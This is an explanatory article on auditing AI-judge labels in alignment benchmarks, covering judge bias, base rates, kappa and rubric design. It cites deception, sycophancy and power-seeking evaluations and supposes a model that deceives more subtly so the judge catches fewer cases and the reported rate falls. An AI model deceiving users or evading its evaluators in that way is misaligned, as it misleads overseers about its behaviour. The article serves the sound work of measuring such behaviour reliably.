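# How much human auditing is needed to trust AI-generated evaluation labels

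## What AI-generated labels are and what a human audit can show

An AI benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's responses. A few lines of code can score arithmetic, but to score deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or compliance with harmful requests, someone has to read each answer and decide whether it shows the behaviour. There may be thousands of answers, so researchers often use another language model, called the judge, to label them and have people read only a sample. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes automated evaluations, often with a language model as the grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure and compare AI capabilities.

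In a human audit, people follow a fixed procedure to label some of the same items as the AI judge. Their labels, called human reference labels, are the standard for checking the judge's labels. How many human labels a benchmark needs depends on what the AI's labels are and how the human labels are used afterwards.

### Item labels, answer keys and grades

An AI may label the test item itself, supply the answer key, or grade a model's output.

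*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) contains the best-known early case of AI-generated item labels. It includes about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 topics, including desire for power and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. Language models wrote the rest and marked which answer displays the behaviour being tested, and crowdworkers spot-checked the results. One question is about whether the AI will ever check its own code without human review, and its label marks "Of course, let's start doing that today" as the power-seeking answer.

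*Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking*, a 2024 re-examination of the items, found that the model Claude 3 Haiku looked power-seeking on 25% of the human-written items and 88% of the model-written ones. Some of the model-written answer choices contained hints such as "(CORRECT)", some questions appeared more than ten times, and the answer keys for the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories were entirely inverted. With two choices per question, an inverted key turns a rate of 12% into one of 88%. Carefully reading a dozen items would expose a wholly inverted key, so people probably didn't miss it because they read too few. The human-written questions are an imperfect standard too. A language model that graded the quality of all the items gave the human-written ones a mean of 7.2 out of 10 and the model-written ones 8.1.

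Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that models write evaluations in minutes, while people need days or months. It adds that the company still relied on people to verify the evaluations, with all the usual problems of human evaluation. Some later work includes more human checking. In Google Research's *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs*, for example, three annotators review every model-written scenario.

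An answer key is a set of reference labels for scoring other systems. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds one for C-SafeQA, a Chinese safety benchmark of 37,660 queries paired with model responses. Three language models label each response safe, unsafe or disputed. If they agree, their label stands, and safety experts inspect a random 20% of these cases. If they split two to one, a fourth model decides, and the experts inspect 40%. If all three differ, the fourth model also decides, and the experts inspect 80%. An expert's verdict overrides the models, but responses the experts don't inspect keep a model's label. The benchmark uses this key to score seven automated safety judges, so a mistake in the key can count against a judge that labeled the response correctly.

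Grades are the most common labels in evaluations of open-ended behaviour. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models for deception in software engineering, such as presenting a requirement as achievable after recognising that it is impossible. An AI judge, Kimi-K2.6, graded all 5,040 responses. Two researchers labelled 100 responses by hand, a third settled disagreements, and the judge matched the settled label on 94 of them. According to *DECOR* (2026), the earlier benchmark DeceptionBench took its labels from an AI judge and provided no hand-made ground truth, so two experts annotated 600 scenarios for DECOR.

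### A worked example: 5,000 transcripts, 200 human readings

The audit problem is easiest to see with grades, because the published score is a count of them. Suppose a judge labels 5,000 transcripts of a tested model for deception, and people label a random 200 of them. Those 200 are the audit sample, the items with both a judge label and a human reference label. Their labels are as follows.

| | People: deceptive | People: not deceptive | Total |
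|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Judge flags | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Judge clears | 4 | 171 | 175 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the human labels are correct and that the sample of 200 has exactly the same proportions as the full 5,000. The full set then contains 500 deceptive transcripts, and the judge flags 625. A real sample would not match the full set exactly, and much of the difficulty of auditing comes from that mismatch.

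Four quantities describe the table:

- The base rate is the true share of items that show the behaviour: 20 of 200, or 10%.
- Sensitivity is the share of deceptive transcripts that the judge flags: 16 of 20, or 0.80.
- Specificity is the share of honest transcripts that it leaves alone: 171 of 180, or 0.95.
- Judge bias is the gap between the rate the judge reports and the rate people would report on the same items. The judge flags 25 of 200, or 12.5%, so the bias is 2.5 percentage points upward.

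The judge overstates the amount of deception by a quarter, despite an agreement rate that most readers would find reassuring. It agrees with people on 187 of the 200 transcripts, or 93.5%, which is about the figure that Liu and colleagues obtained. The 4 misses and 9 false alarms partly cancel, leaving a bias of 5 extra flags.

### Why more judge labels do not help

A rate measured on one set of transcripts would differ somewhat on another set of the same size. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For a rate *p* over *n* independent items, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so it halves when *n* quadruples.

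A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. If someone repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the quantity being estimated. For a judge's score, that quantity is the rate at which the judge flags transcripts, which may differ from the rate at which the tested model deceives.

The estimate from the 5,000 judge labels has a standard error of about 0.47 points and an interval of 11.6% to 13.4%, which excludes the true value of 10%. Having the judge label more transcripts would only narrow the interval around the wrong value, 12.5%. Ten times as many transcripts would give an interval of 12.2% to 12.8%, and a hundred times as many would give one within a tenth of a point of 12.5%. The 200 human labels alone give a very wide interval, 5.8% to 14.2%, but it is centred on the true value.

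Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the reason in one identity (they count correct responses where the example counts deceptive ones, but the algebra is the same):

$$\text{reported rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})$$

The first term is the deception the judge catches, and the second is the honest behaviour it flags by mistake. In the example, 0.80 × 0.10 gives 8% and 0.05 × 0.90 gives 4.5%, for a total of 12.5%. The formula doesn't include the number of transcripts, so judging more of them doesn't change the result.

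The same judge can overestimate or underestimate how often a behaviour occurs, depending on how common it is. When deception is rare, there are many honest transcripts to flag by mistake and few deceptive ones to miss. At a base rate of 2%, this judge flags 6.5% of transcripts, more than three times the true rate, and for a model that never deceives it flags 5%. At a base rate of 40%, it flags only 35%. The two kinds of error cancel out when the base rate equals (1 − specificity) / [(1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)], which is 20% for this judge. Alignment benchmarks often measure behaviour that developers have worked to make rare, so false alarms can make up most of a score.

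A judge that gets absolute rates wrong still ranks models correctly if its sensitivity and specificity are the same for every tested model (and add up to more than 1). It then compresses differences but keeps their order. For example, true rates of 10% and 2% become 12.5% and 6.5%, a gap of 6 points instead of 8. But sensitivity and specificity may differ between models. Suppose a new version of the model deceives just as often, but more subtly, so that the judge catches half of the cases instead of four fifths. The reported rate falls from 12.5% to 9.5%, which the developer could mistake for an improvement. Lee and colleagues warn more generally that some apparent advances may be artefacts of the evaluation.

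High agreement can also hide a bias in the opposite direction from the example's. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) includes an audit of 200 responses on which its judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were harmful responses that the judge had called safe. That judge under-reports harm, while the one in the worked example over-reports deception, and their agreement figures are half a point apart. (The researchers drew 100 responses that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had cleared, so the counts do not translate directly into rates for their benchmark.)

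Correlation measures how closely two sets of labels rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. If 1 stands for "deceptive" and 0 for "not deceptive", the judge and human labels in the table have a correlation of 0.68. Correlation is useful because it indicates how well we can predict a human label that nobody has collected from the judge's label. But it also misses some errors, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. A judge that scored every transcript two points higher than people do would correlate with them perfectly.

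Bloom, Anthropic's software for automated tests of behaviours like sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation, uses a judge to score each transcript from 1 to 10. Its headline figure is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more, so a constant shift in the judge's scores could change the result. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) compared 11 candidate judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, reached a Spearman correlation of 0.86, which measures agreement in ranking and can miss such a shift. The researchers also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, found the closest agreement at the two ends, and saw no systematic error in the few large disagreements. But 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours leave only three or four per behaviour, too few to measure bias in any one of them.

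### Permission or data

Two teams could collect the 200 human labels of the worked example in exactly the same way and publish different results.

One team uses the audit to decide whether the judge can replace human raters. It computes the 93.5% agreement, decides that this is good enough, and reports the judge's rate of 12.5%, mentioning the human labels only in the methods section. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes this as the common practice: researchers collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, compare them with the judge's, and, once agreement passes some threshold, discard the human ratings and rely on the judge alone. The audits of Bloom and SWE-DeceptionBench both served to choose a judge and justify relying on it, and the published rates are based on the judge's labels. In SWE-DeceptionBench, six disagreements in a hundred could bias the rate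 on the audited items by anything from zero to six points in either direction, and the agreement figure alone doesn't show the size or direction of that bias.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces the arbitrary threshold for accepting a model's labels with a more careful statistical procedure that needs only a modest set of human-annotated examples. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to projects where different people annotated different items. It repeatedly draws a panel of human labels for each item, swaps one of them for the model's, and tests whether agreement within the mixed panel is no worse than within the all-human one. About 100 items are often enough. But the test only checks whether the model is an acceptable substitute for one more annotator. A judge can pass with a bias of 2.5 points, because a single human annotator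 may well be that far off too, and this bias does not average away across 5,000 transcripts.

The other team treats the labels as data. It has verdicts from both the judge and people on 200 transcripts, so it can estimate how far the judge's rate is from the human rate and adjust the score, with an interval that reflects how few transcripts people read. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) is one family of methods for doing this. Kim proposes a related design from missing-data statistics, in which human ratings are the quantity of interest, most of them are missing, and the judge's ratings help fill the gaps.

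Kim argues against permission partly because high agreement does not prove that the judge is rating the same thing as people are, and partly because agreement is uneven. She cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and models, measured by a weighted form of kappa (which discounts chance agreement), ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. She allows that substitution may be acceptable for low-stakes benchmarking. A small audit also seems reasonable when it is used only to pick the best of three judges, but the same audit is harder to defend when it has to support a published rate.

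To use human labels as data for correcting bias in the AI labels, researchers must control each transcript's chance of being read by a human, and every transcript must have some chance. Audits that only decide whether the AI labels are good enough to use don't usually require this. If researchers pick 200 of 5,000 transcripts at random, each has a 4% chance. In a convenience sample the chances are unknown, and the AI labels' bias on the transcripts people happened to read may differ from their bias on the rest.

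## Setting the human standard the judge is checked against

Correcting a judge's score with human labels moves it towards the rate the human readers would have reported. If those readers misunderstand the rubric (the written instructions for labelling) or rely on the judge's verdicts, their errors carry into the published figure. The worked example assumed that the 200 human labels were correct. A real team can't assume that, and most of the precautions it can take have to come before anyone reads a transcript.

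### Who labels, and with what rubric

Sycophancy is a good test of a rubric, because a model that reassures an anxious user may be flattering them or just being kind. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as sycophantic only if three conditions are met. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, that the model could go along with. The response must shift towards that cue, and the shift must damage the response's honesty or reasoning, for example by leaving out a correction the user needed. Annotators answered yes, no or indeterminate for each condition and recorded their evidence.

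Three annotators independently applied this rubric to 48 synthetic interactions. Krippendorff's alpha measures their agreement, corrected for chance, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| | Pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---:|---:|
| User cue | 80.6% | 0.46 |
| Shift towards the cue | 83.3% | 0.64 |
| Damage to honesty or reasoning | 87.5% | 0.72 |
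| Final label | 86.1% | 0.67 |

The annotators agreed most on the damage condition, although it looks like the hardest to judge, and least on whether the user had expressed a view at all (the cue). Part of the gap in alpha arises because most items contained a cue, so two annotators would often have agreed by chance, which alpha corrects for. But raw agreement was also lowest on the cue, and the cue matters because a "no" on it makes the final label "not sycophantic" whatever the other answers are.

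The conditions favoured agreement, because two of the three annotators had co-written the paper and knew what the rubric was supposed to mean. Even so, any two annotators gave different final labels to about 14% of the interactions, though Li and colleagues treat their results as preliminary. A judge that disagreed with one of them equally often would be doing as well as another annotator. The judge in the worked example disagreed with people on 6.5% of transcripts, but that rate is hard to assess without knowing how often the people disagreed with each other.

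The choice of labellers also affects what the benchmark measures. Crowdworkers' labels show what ordinary readers notice. Specialists may catch a misleading technical claim that most users would accept, so the same model can have a higher deception rate when specialists do the labelling. Neither rate is wrong, but a team should say which it is reporting.

### Items with more than one defensible label

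Even careful readers would sometimes disagree. If a tested model leaves out an important fact and the transcript doesn't show whether it had noticed the fact, a single reader might find both "deceptive" and "not deceptive" reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy and attribute it to missing context and incomplete definitions of the property being rated.

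Most audits make readers pick one label even when a transcript is open to either. This can make a good judge look bad. Suppose readers find 30 of the 200 transcripts open to either label and, when forced to choose, call all 30 "not deceptive". One judge also finds those 30 ambiguous but calls them "deceptive", so its agreement with the readers can't exceed 85%. A second judge misses the ambiguity and misreads some of the clear cases, but it also defaults to "not deceptive" and reaches 92%. Based on agreement, the team would choose the second judge, although the first understands the transcripts better.

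Guerdan and colleagues instead let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, called a response set. They prove that nobody can recover the response sets from forced choices alone unless the task is "fully specified", meaning the instructions settle what to do when several labels fit. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, they found that choosing a judge by forced-choice agreement could give one that performed up to 31% worse than the judge their response-set method selected. In an earlier version of the toxicity experiment, with eight candidates, Mistral Small was the best judge by response sets and the second worst by forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first by forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

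However, the human response sets in these experiments came from a model, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers varied the probability that a person who had answered "no" would also have accepted "yes". When that probability was below roughly 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure selected judges almost as well as response sets did. The experiments therefore show how badly forced choice can go wrong, but not how often it does. A team can check its own case by having people rate a small set of items using both forced choices and response sets. In the experiments, about 100 of these paired ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit of response sets.

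The simplest remedy is a "maybe" option with instructions to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. The "indeterminate" option in the sycophancy pilot covers cases with too little evidence, but not cases where the reader has the full transcript and a vague definition supports either label. With a "maybe" option, the team can report a range. If people call 20 of 200 transcripts deceptive and another 10 "maybe", the rate is 10% or 15%, depending on whether the benchmark's user counts the "maybe" cases as deceptive.

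### Keeping the judge's label out of sight

Showing people the judge's label and asking them to confirm or correct it can bias their labels toward the judge's, even if it saves time. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this in a preregistered experiment in which 410 crowdworkers tagged quotes from community conversations with themes from a fixed list, with five people per quote. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by a language model. Majorities of the unaided workers chose 40% of GPT-4's tags. When workers could see the tags, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them, even when the screen said the tags came from an AI.

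Highlighting GPT-4's tags in advance made the model look much better. Its tags were the same in both cases, but its F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong tags, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the aided ones. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five workers chose also rose, from 8% to 38%, so a team that checked only whether its workers agreed with one another would have been reassured. The measured frequency of some themes changed too, with basing decisions on data going from 4 quotes to 19. The suggestions didn't save time, as workers spent an average of 54 seconds on each quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, though they also had to answer an extra question about the suggestions.

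*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's suggestions similarly influenced four policy experts who labelled interview transcripts by topic. Experts who worked unaided assigned 44% of the labels that GPT-4 had assigned, and those who saw its suggestions assigned 71%. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts worked much faster with suggestions, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. The study covered only four transcripts, and neither experiment proves that the suggestions made the labels worse, since some may have drawn attention to themes that people had overlooked. But an audit needs an independent opinion, which has to be formed without seeing the judge's verdict.

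In the worked example, people and the judge disagree on 13 transcripts. Only the judge calls 9 of these deceptive, and only the people call the other 4 deceptive. Suppose the people had seen the judge's labels and switched to them on 6 of the 9 and 2 of the 4. They would then have called 24 transcripts deceptive instead of 20. Agreement would rise from 93.5% to 97.5%, and the measured judge bias would fall from 2.5 points to half a point. The judge would be as biased as before, but the audit would no longer detect most of the bias.

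Readers should therefore record their own label before they see the judge's. The team should also shuffle the transcripts, because their order can reveal the judge's verdict, for example if all the flagged ones come first.

### How many people should read each transcript

With a fixed budget, a team can have many transcripts read once or fewer transcripts read several times. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

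Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved in *Don't Label Twice* that, with a large enough budget, collecting a single label per item gives the best chance of identifying the more accurate of two binary classifiers, which could be two candidate judges. They found no exception in a numerical search over several billion smaller cases.

The argument, roughly, is that label errors shrink the expected gap between the two classifiers by a factor of 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the probability that each human label is correct. Taking the majority of three labels restores some of the gap, multiplying it by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1.5. Using the same number of labels to cover three times as many items improves precision by a factor of the square root of 3, or about 1.73. If readers are right 80% of the time, majority voting gives a gain of 1.32, compared with 1.73 from labelling more items. The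 theorem can fail if label errors systematically favour the worse classifier, if majority voting improves the labels mainly where that helps the better one, or if items are expensive. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) offers some empirical support, finding that rating *n* documents once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

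*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), from Google Research, examines the same trade-off and seems at first to contradict this. It concludes that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that reliable results often need more than ten. In the full paper, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), the researchers fitted a simulator to real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety, offensiveness and job-related tweets. For each item, the simulator generated human ratings, responses from a model that matched the human distribution, and responses from a second model with added noise. They then tested how reliably they could distinguish the two models with total budgets of 100 to 50,000 ratings and 1 to 500 raters per item.

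The best design depended on the measure. Adding items helped more than adding raters when measuring how often a model matched the majority vote, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt. Adding raters helped more when measuring how closely a model reproduced the whole spread of human opinion, because one or two ratings per item can't show how divided people are. With a well-chosen design, about 1,000 ratings in total were enough on at least one measure for every dataset. The simulation's implications for audits are limited, though, because each model also produced as many responses per item as there were raters. Some of the benefit of adding raters therefore came from having more data on the models, which a judge that gives each transcript one label doesn't provide.

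A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounted for the habits raters carry from one item to the next. This raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100 in one analysis of the chatbot-safety data, and from 9 to 20 in one analysis of the toxicity data. Small audits face the same concern, because if two people each read 100 transcripts and one is unusually strict, that strictness affects half of the labels.

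Neither line of work covers estimating how often a rare behaviour occurs, which is the most common use of an audit in alignment benchmarks. Errors in human labels usually shrink the difference between two classifiers without reversing it, but they bias an estimated rate. Suppose 10% of transcripts are deceptive, readers are right 95% of the time on both deceptive and honest transcripts, their errors are independent, and the team has time for 600 readings. Reading 600 transcripts once each would give a rate of about 14%, with a 95% interval of 11.2% to 16.8%, which excludes the true 10%. Reading 200 transcripts three times each and taking the majority label would give 10.6%, with a wider interval of 6.3% to 14.8% that includes it. So one reading per transcript may be the best way to choose between two judges but a poor way to estimate a deception rate.

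The team can get the same majority label with fewer readings if two people read every transcript and a third reads only those on which the first two disagree, without seeing their labels. In this example, the first two would disagree on about 19 of the 200 transcripts, so the team would need about 419 readings instead of 600.

When the final label is an average of several people's scores, a pilot can help set the number of raters. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark for drawings made by language models, uses a pilot of 30 drawings to estimate *r*, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of *k* ratings has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so a reliability of 0.75 requires 3(1 − *r*)/*r* raters, rounded up. Using cautious estimates of *r*, *PainterBench* needed 12 ratings per drawing for creativity and 8 for recognisability.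 If alpha in the sycophancy pilot roughly approximates *r*, the same target would require two raters for the final label and four for the user cue.

### Settling disagreements

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) combined crowdworkers' labels both by majority vote and by a strict rule that marked a text as inconsistent with its source if even one worker objected. In safety work, a strict rule can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour. With three readers who are each right 95% of the time, flagging every transcript that any of them calls deceptive would give a measured rate of 23% when the true rate is 10%.

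In adjudication, someone examines the disputed items and decides on a label. In the same study, two experts labelled items separately and then discussed the ones they disagreed on. Discussion can bring out a line that one reader missed, which a vote can't do. It can also let the more confident person win. The final labels don't show how much the readers disagreed, so the team should keep the original labels and publish the disagreement rate. When disagreement reflects real differences of opinion, as it may for offensiveness, the team can keep the whole distribution and report, for example, that 60% of readers found a response offensive.

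### When the judge may be more accurate than the readers

A serious objection to checking the judge against people is that the judge may be better at the task than they are, and this objection gets stronger as models improve. If the true rate of deception were 10%, a perfect judge would report 10%, but the readers from the earlier example, labelling each transcript once, would report 14%. The judge would then appear to understate deception by 4 points, and correcting its score to match the readers would make it wrong.

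Nahum and colleagues looked for this kind of human error in four existing datasets, whose labels state whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They had an ensemble of four language models relabel 160 examples from each. Where the models disagreed with the original label, two experts from the paper's own team of authors labelled the example again without seeing either label. They found that 6% to 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. With the corrected labels, the models' measured performance rose by up to 15%.

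Across the four datasets, however, the experts sided with the models in a little under half of the disputes. The original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time only when the ensemble was more than 95% confident. The design also favoured the models, because the experts re-examined only the examples on which the models and the original label disagreed. With two possible labels, every correction therefore turned an apparent model error into a correct answer. Errors that the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the data, so the true error rates may be higher than the reported ones. A team that reviews its own audit should recheck a random sample of the agreements along with the disagreements, without telling the reviewers which are which.

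Even if the readers are fallible, an audit can establish how closely the judge reproduces a procedure with specified readers, a rubric and a rule for settling disputes. This is useful because other people can repeat the procedure and criticize it. But the audit can't establish that the procedure detects deception. If a lie is too subtle for both the readers and the judge, they will agree that the transcript is honest. When the readers and the judge disagree, the audit can't show which is right. To show that a judge is better than the readers, a team needs a stronger standard, such as experts with more time and information, or transcripts built so that the team already knows the answer.

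### When to repair the rubric before buying more labels

Extra readers can average out lapses of attention, but they can't fix a rubric that careful people interpret differently. Dorner and Hardt describe an extreme case in which people always label some items correctly and always label the others incorrectly, so a majority vote is no better than one label.

A small pilot can separate labeling mistakes from ambiguity in the rubric. Three people independently label about 50 transcripts, then reread the rubric and every transcript on which they differed. Some disagreements will disappear because somebody missed a sentence. In the rest, people can still defend different labels using the rubric.

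A reasonable rule is to repair the rubric first if the share of transcripts still in dispute is larger than the margin of error the team wants for its score. The human rate could shift by as much as that share depending on who reads the transcripts, and more labels would not reduce the shift. In the worked example, 200 human labels give a margin of about 4 points. If 5 of the 50 pilot transcripts are still in dispute, the definition of deception alone could move the rate by 10 points, four times the judge bias the audit is trying to measure. If only one is still in dispute, the rubric is probably good enough, and the money is better spent on more readings. Fifty transcripts give only a crude estimate, so a result near the margin is a reason to run a larger pilot.

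The team can repair the rubric by ruling on the kind of case that caused the dispute, or by defining a "maybe" option. It should test the revised rubric on new transcripts, since the readers have already argued about the old ones, and give the judge the same wording. It should also finish the rubric before comparing any human labels with the judge's. Otherwise it may rewrite the definition of deception until the judge looks accurate.

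## Measuring agreement between the judge and people

After people label the audit sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, the team can compare the two sets of labels. Most published audits reduce the comparison to one number, usually percent agreement or Cohen's kappa. Either can be high even when the judge's reported rate is very inaccurate, and kappa can fall sharply even when the judge has not changed.

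### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which the judge and people give the same label. In the worked example, it is 187 of 200, or 93.5%.

Much of this agreement would occur even if the judge handed out its flags at random. People call 10% of the transcripts deceptive, and the judge flags 12.5%. With random flags, both would say "deceptive" on 0.10 × 0.125, or 1.25%, of the transcripts, and both would say "not deceptive" on 0.90 × 0.875, or 78.75%. They would agree on 80% by chance. Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

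$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For the worked example, kappa is (0.935 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 0.675. A perfect judge would get 1, and a judge that flags at random would get about 0.

In 1977 the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch gave names to ranges of kappa, and papers still quote them. Values up to 0.20 are "slight" agreement, up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Landis and Koch admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. On their scale, the judge in the worked example has "substantial" agreement with people, but the deception rate calculated from its labels is still a quarter too high.

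### The same judge at different base rates

Suppose the judge always catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and always clears 95% of honest ones, and only the amount of deception changes.

| True rate of deception | Rate the judge reports | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 42.5% | 87.5% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 20.0% | 92.0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 12.5% | 93.5% | 0.675 |
| 2% | 6.5% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
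| 1% | 5.75% | 94.9% | 0.22 |

As deception gets rarer, percent agreement rises and kappa falls sharply, which statisticians call the prevalence effect. Agreement rises because the judge labels honest transcripts more accurately than deceptive ones, and honest transcripts make up a growing share of the set. Kappa falls because it discounts chance agreement, which is high when both labellers say "not deceptive" nearly all the time. At a base rate of 1%, chance agreement is 93.4%, so the judge's 94.9% is only a small improvement.

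Kappa is also the same at base rates of 50% and 20%, although the judge understates the rate of deception by 7.5 points at 50% and gets it exactly right at 20%. Kappa alone therefore can't show which of the two estimates is more accurate.

Kappa can also rise when the judge's errors become more one-sided, which is called the bias effect. Suppose the judge and people still agree on the same 187 transcripts. If the 13 disagreements are 7 false alarms and 6 misses, the judge's rate is half a percentage point above the human rate, and kappa is 0.675. If all 13 are false alarms, the judge's rate is 6.5 percentage points too high, but kappa rises slightly, to 0.678. Two labellers who use a label at different rates would agree less often by chance, so the same observed agreement gives a slightly higher kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described both effects as paradoxes of kappa in 1990.

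### Why a low kappa can be right

Kappa can rank judges correctly on a rare behaviour when percent agreement doesn't, although some researchers treat a low kappa in such cases as a statistical accident caused by the prevalence effect. At a base rate of 1%, a useless judge that clears every transcript without reading it agrees with people 99% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the working judge. Its kappa is 0, compared with 0.22 for the working judge.

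The working judge's 0.22 also reflects a real weakness. If 50 of 5,000 transcripts are deceptive, the judge flags 40 of them along with about 248 honest ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. With the same error rates, 94% of its flags would be correct if half the transcripts were deceptive, so flagging accurately is harder when the behaviour is rare.

Kappa is therefore a reasonable measure of how well two sets of labels match on one set of items, but a poor guide to how well they would match on another. A team might validate its judge on a test set that is half deceptive, get a kappa of 0.75, and then run the judge on ordinary conversations, of which 1% are deceptive. Kappa on those conversations would be 0.22.

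How people choose the audit sample matters for the same reason. If the auditors in the worked example had read 100 flagged and 100 cleared transcripts instead of a random 200, the same judge would have had about 81% agreement and a kappa of about 0.62. Anyone comparing agreement figures from two audits needs to know how each team drew its sample.

### How precise kappa is in a small audit

A simple approximation to the standard error of kappa treats the chance agreement as known:

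$$\text{SE}(\kappa) \approx \frac{1}{1 - p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1 - p_o)}{n}}$$

With 200 transcripts, this gives a standard error of 0.087 and a 95% interval of 0.50 to 0.85. That range runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect", so the audit is too small to establish that agreement is "substantial". With 50 transcripts and the same proportions, the interval would be roughly 0.33 to 1, or from "fair" to perfect.

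The intervals are wide because only 20 of the 200 transcripts are deceptive by the human labels. The judge flags 16 of them, which gives a 95% interval for sensitivity of about 0.58 to 0.92 (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts). The interval for specificity, which rests on 180 transcripts, is 0.91 to 0.97. An audit of 50 would contain about five deceptive transcripts, so one more miss would lower the measured sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

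This also limits how much a team can learn by comparing judges. If one judge has a kappa of 0.68 and another has 0.74 on 200 transcripts, the difference could easily be due to chance. Having both judges label the same transcripts does make the comparison more precise than two separate audits would, though.

### What the alternatives to kappa repair

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad, which is wrong for ratings. If people score a transcript 7 out of 10, a judge that gives it 8 has done better than one that gives it 2. Weighted kappa penalises disagreements according to their size, most often by the square of the distance between the two scores.

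But a judge can have a high weighted kappa even if it always errs in the same direction. Suppose human scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the judge adds one point to each of them. With squared penalties, weighted kappa is then 2 × 2² / (2 × 2² + 1²), or 0.89, which is "almost perfect" on the Landis and Koch scale. With this judge, a benchmark like Bloom, which counts transcripts scoring 7 or more, would also count every transcript that people scored 6.

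Krippendorff's alpha, which the sycophancy pilot used for its three annotators, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if all the labels were pooled and reassigned at random. It works with any number of labellers, with missing labels, and with either categories or ratings. With two labellers and a yes-or-no label, though, it is usually almost identical to kappa (both are 0.675 in the worked example), so prevalence affects it in the same way.

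Gwet's AC1 is meant to correct the prevalence effect by using a different formula for chance agreement, 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of items the two labellers labelled "deceptive". Chance agreement is small when a label is rare, because the formula treats agreement on a very common label as mostly genuine. In the worked example, it falls from 80% to 20%, and AC1 is 0.92.

The choice of statistic can thus change how the same data are described. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two bilingual volunteers per language check whether translated test items had kept their intended meaning. Their paper, *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, reports that the volunteers agreed on 90.2% of items across 38 languages, with a kappa of 0.725, an alpha of 0.724 and an AC1 of 0.884. The agreement was "substantial" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Shah and colleagues argue that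 AC1 is especially important here because skewed ratings deflate kappa.

AC1 is a bad way to find out whether a judge can detect a rare behaviour, because it can score a useless judge above a working one. At a base rate of 1%, the working judge has an AC1 of 0.94, and a judge that clears everything has 0.99. AC1 may still be reasonable for checking whether two conscientious people understood their instructions.

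Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or 0.875 in the worked example. Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.75, which gives the same information on a different scale. Neither changes with the base rate, and the useless judge gets a J of 0. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on two models, the measured difference between them is the true difference multiplied by J.

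However, J doesn't determine the bias. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 also has a J of 0.75, but at a base rate of 10%, it would report 27.5% deception instead of 12.5%. The team should publish sensitivity and specificity separately, because averaging them hides which kind of mistake the judge makes.

### The alternative annotator test

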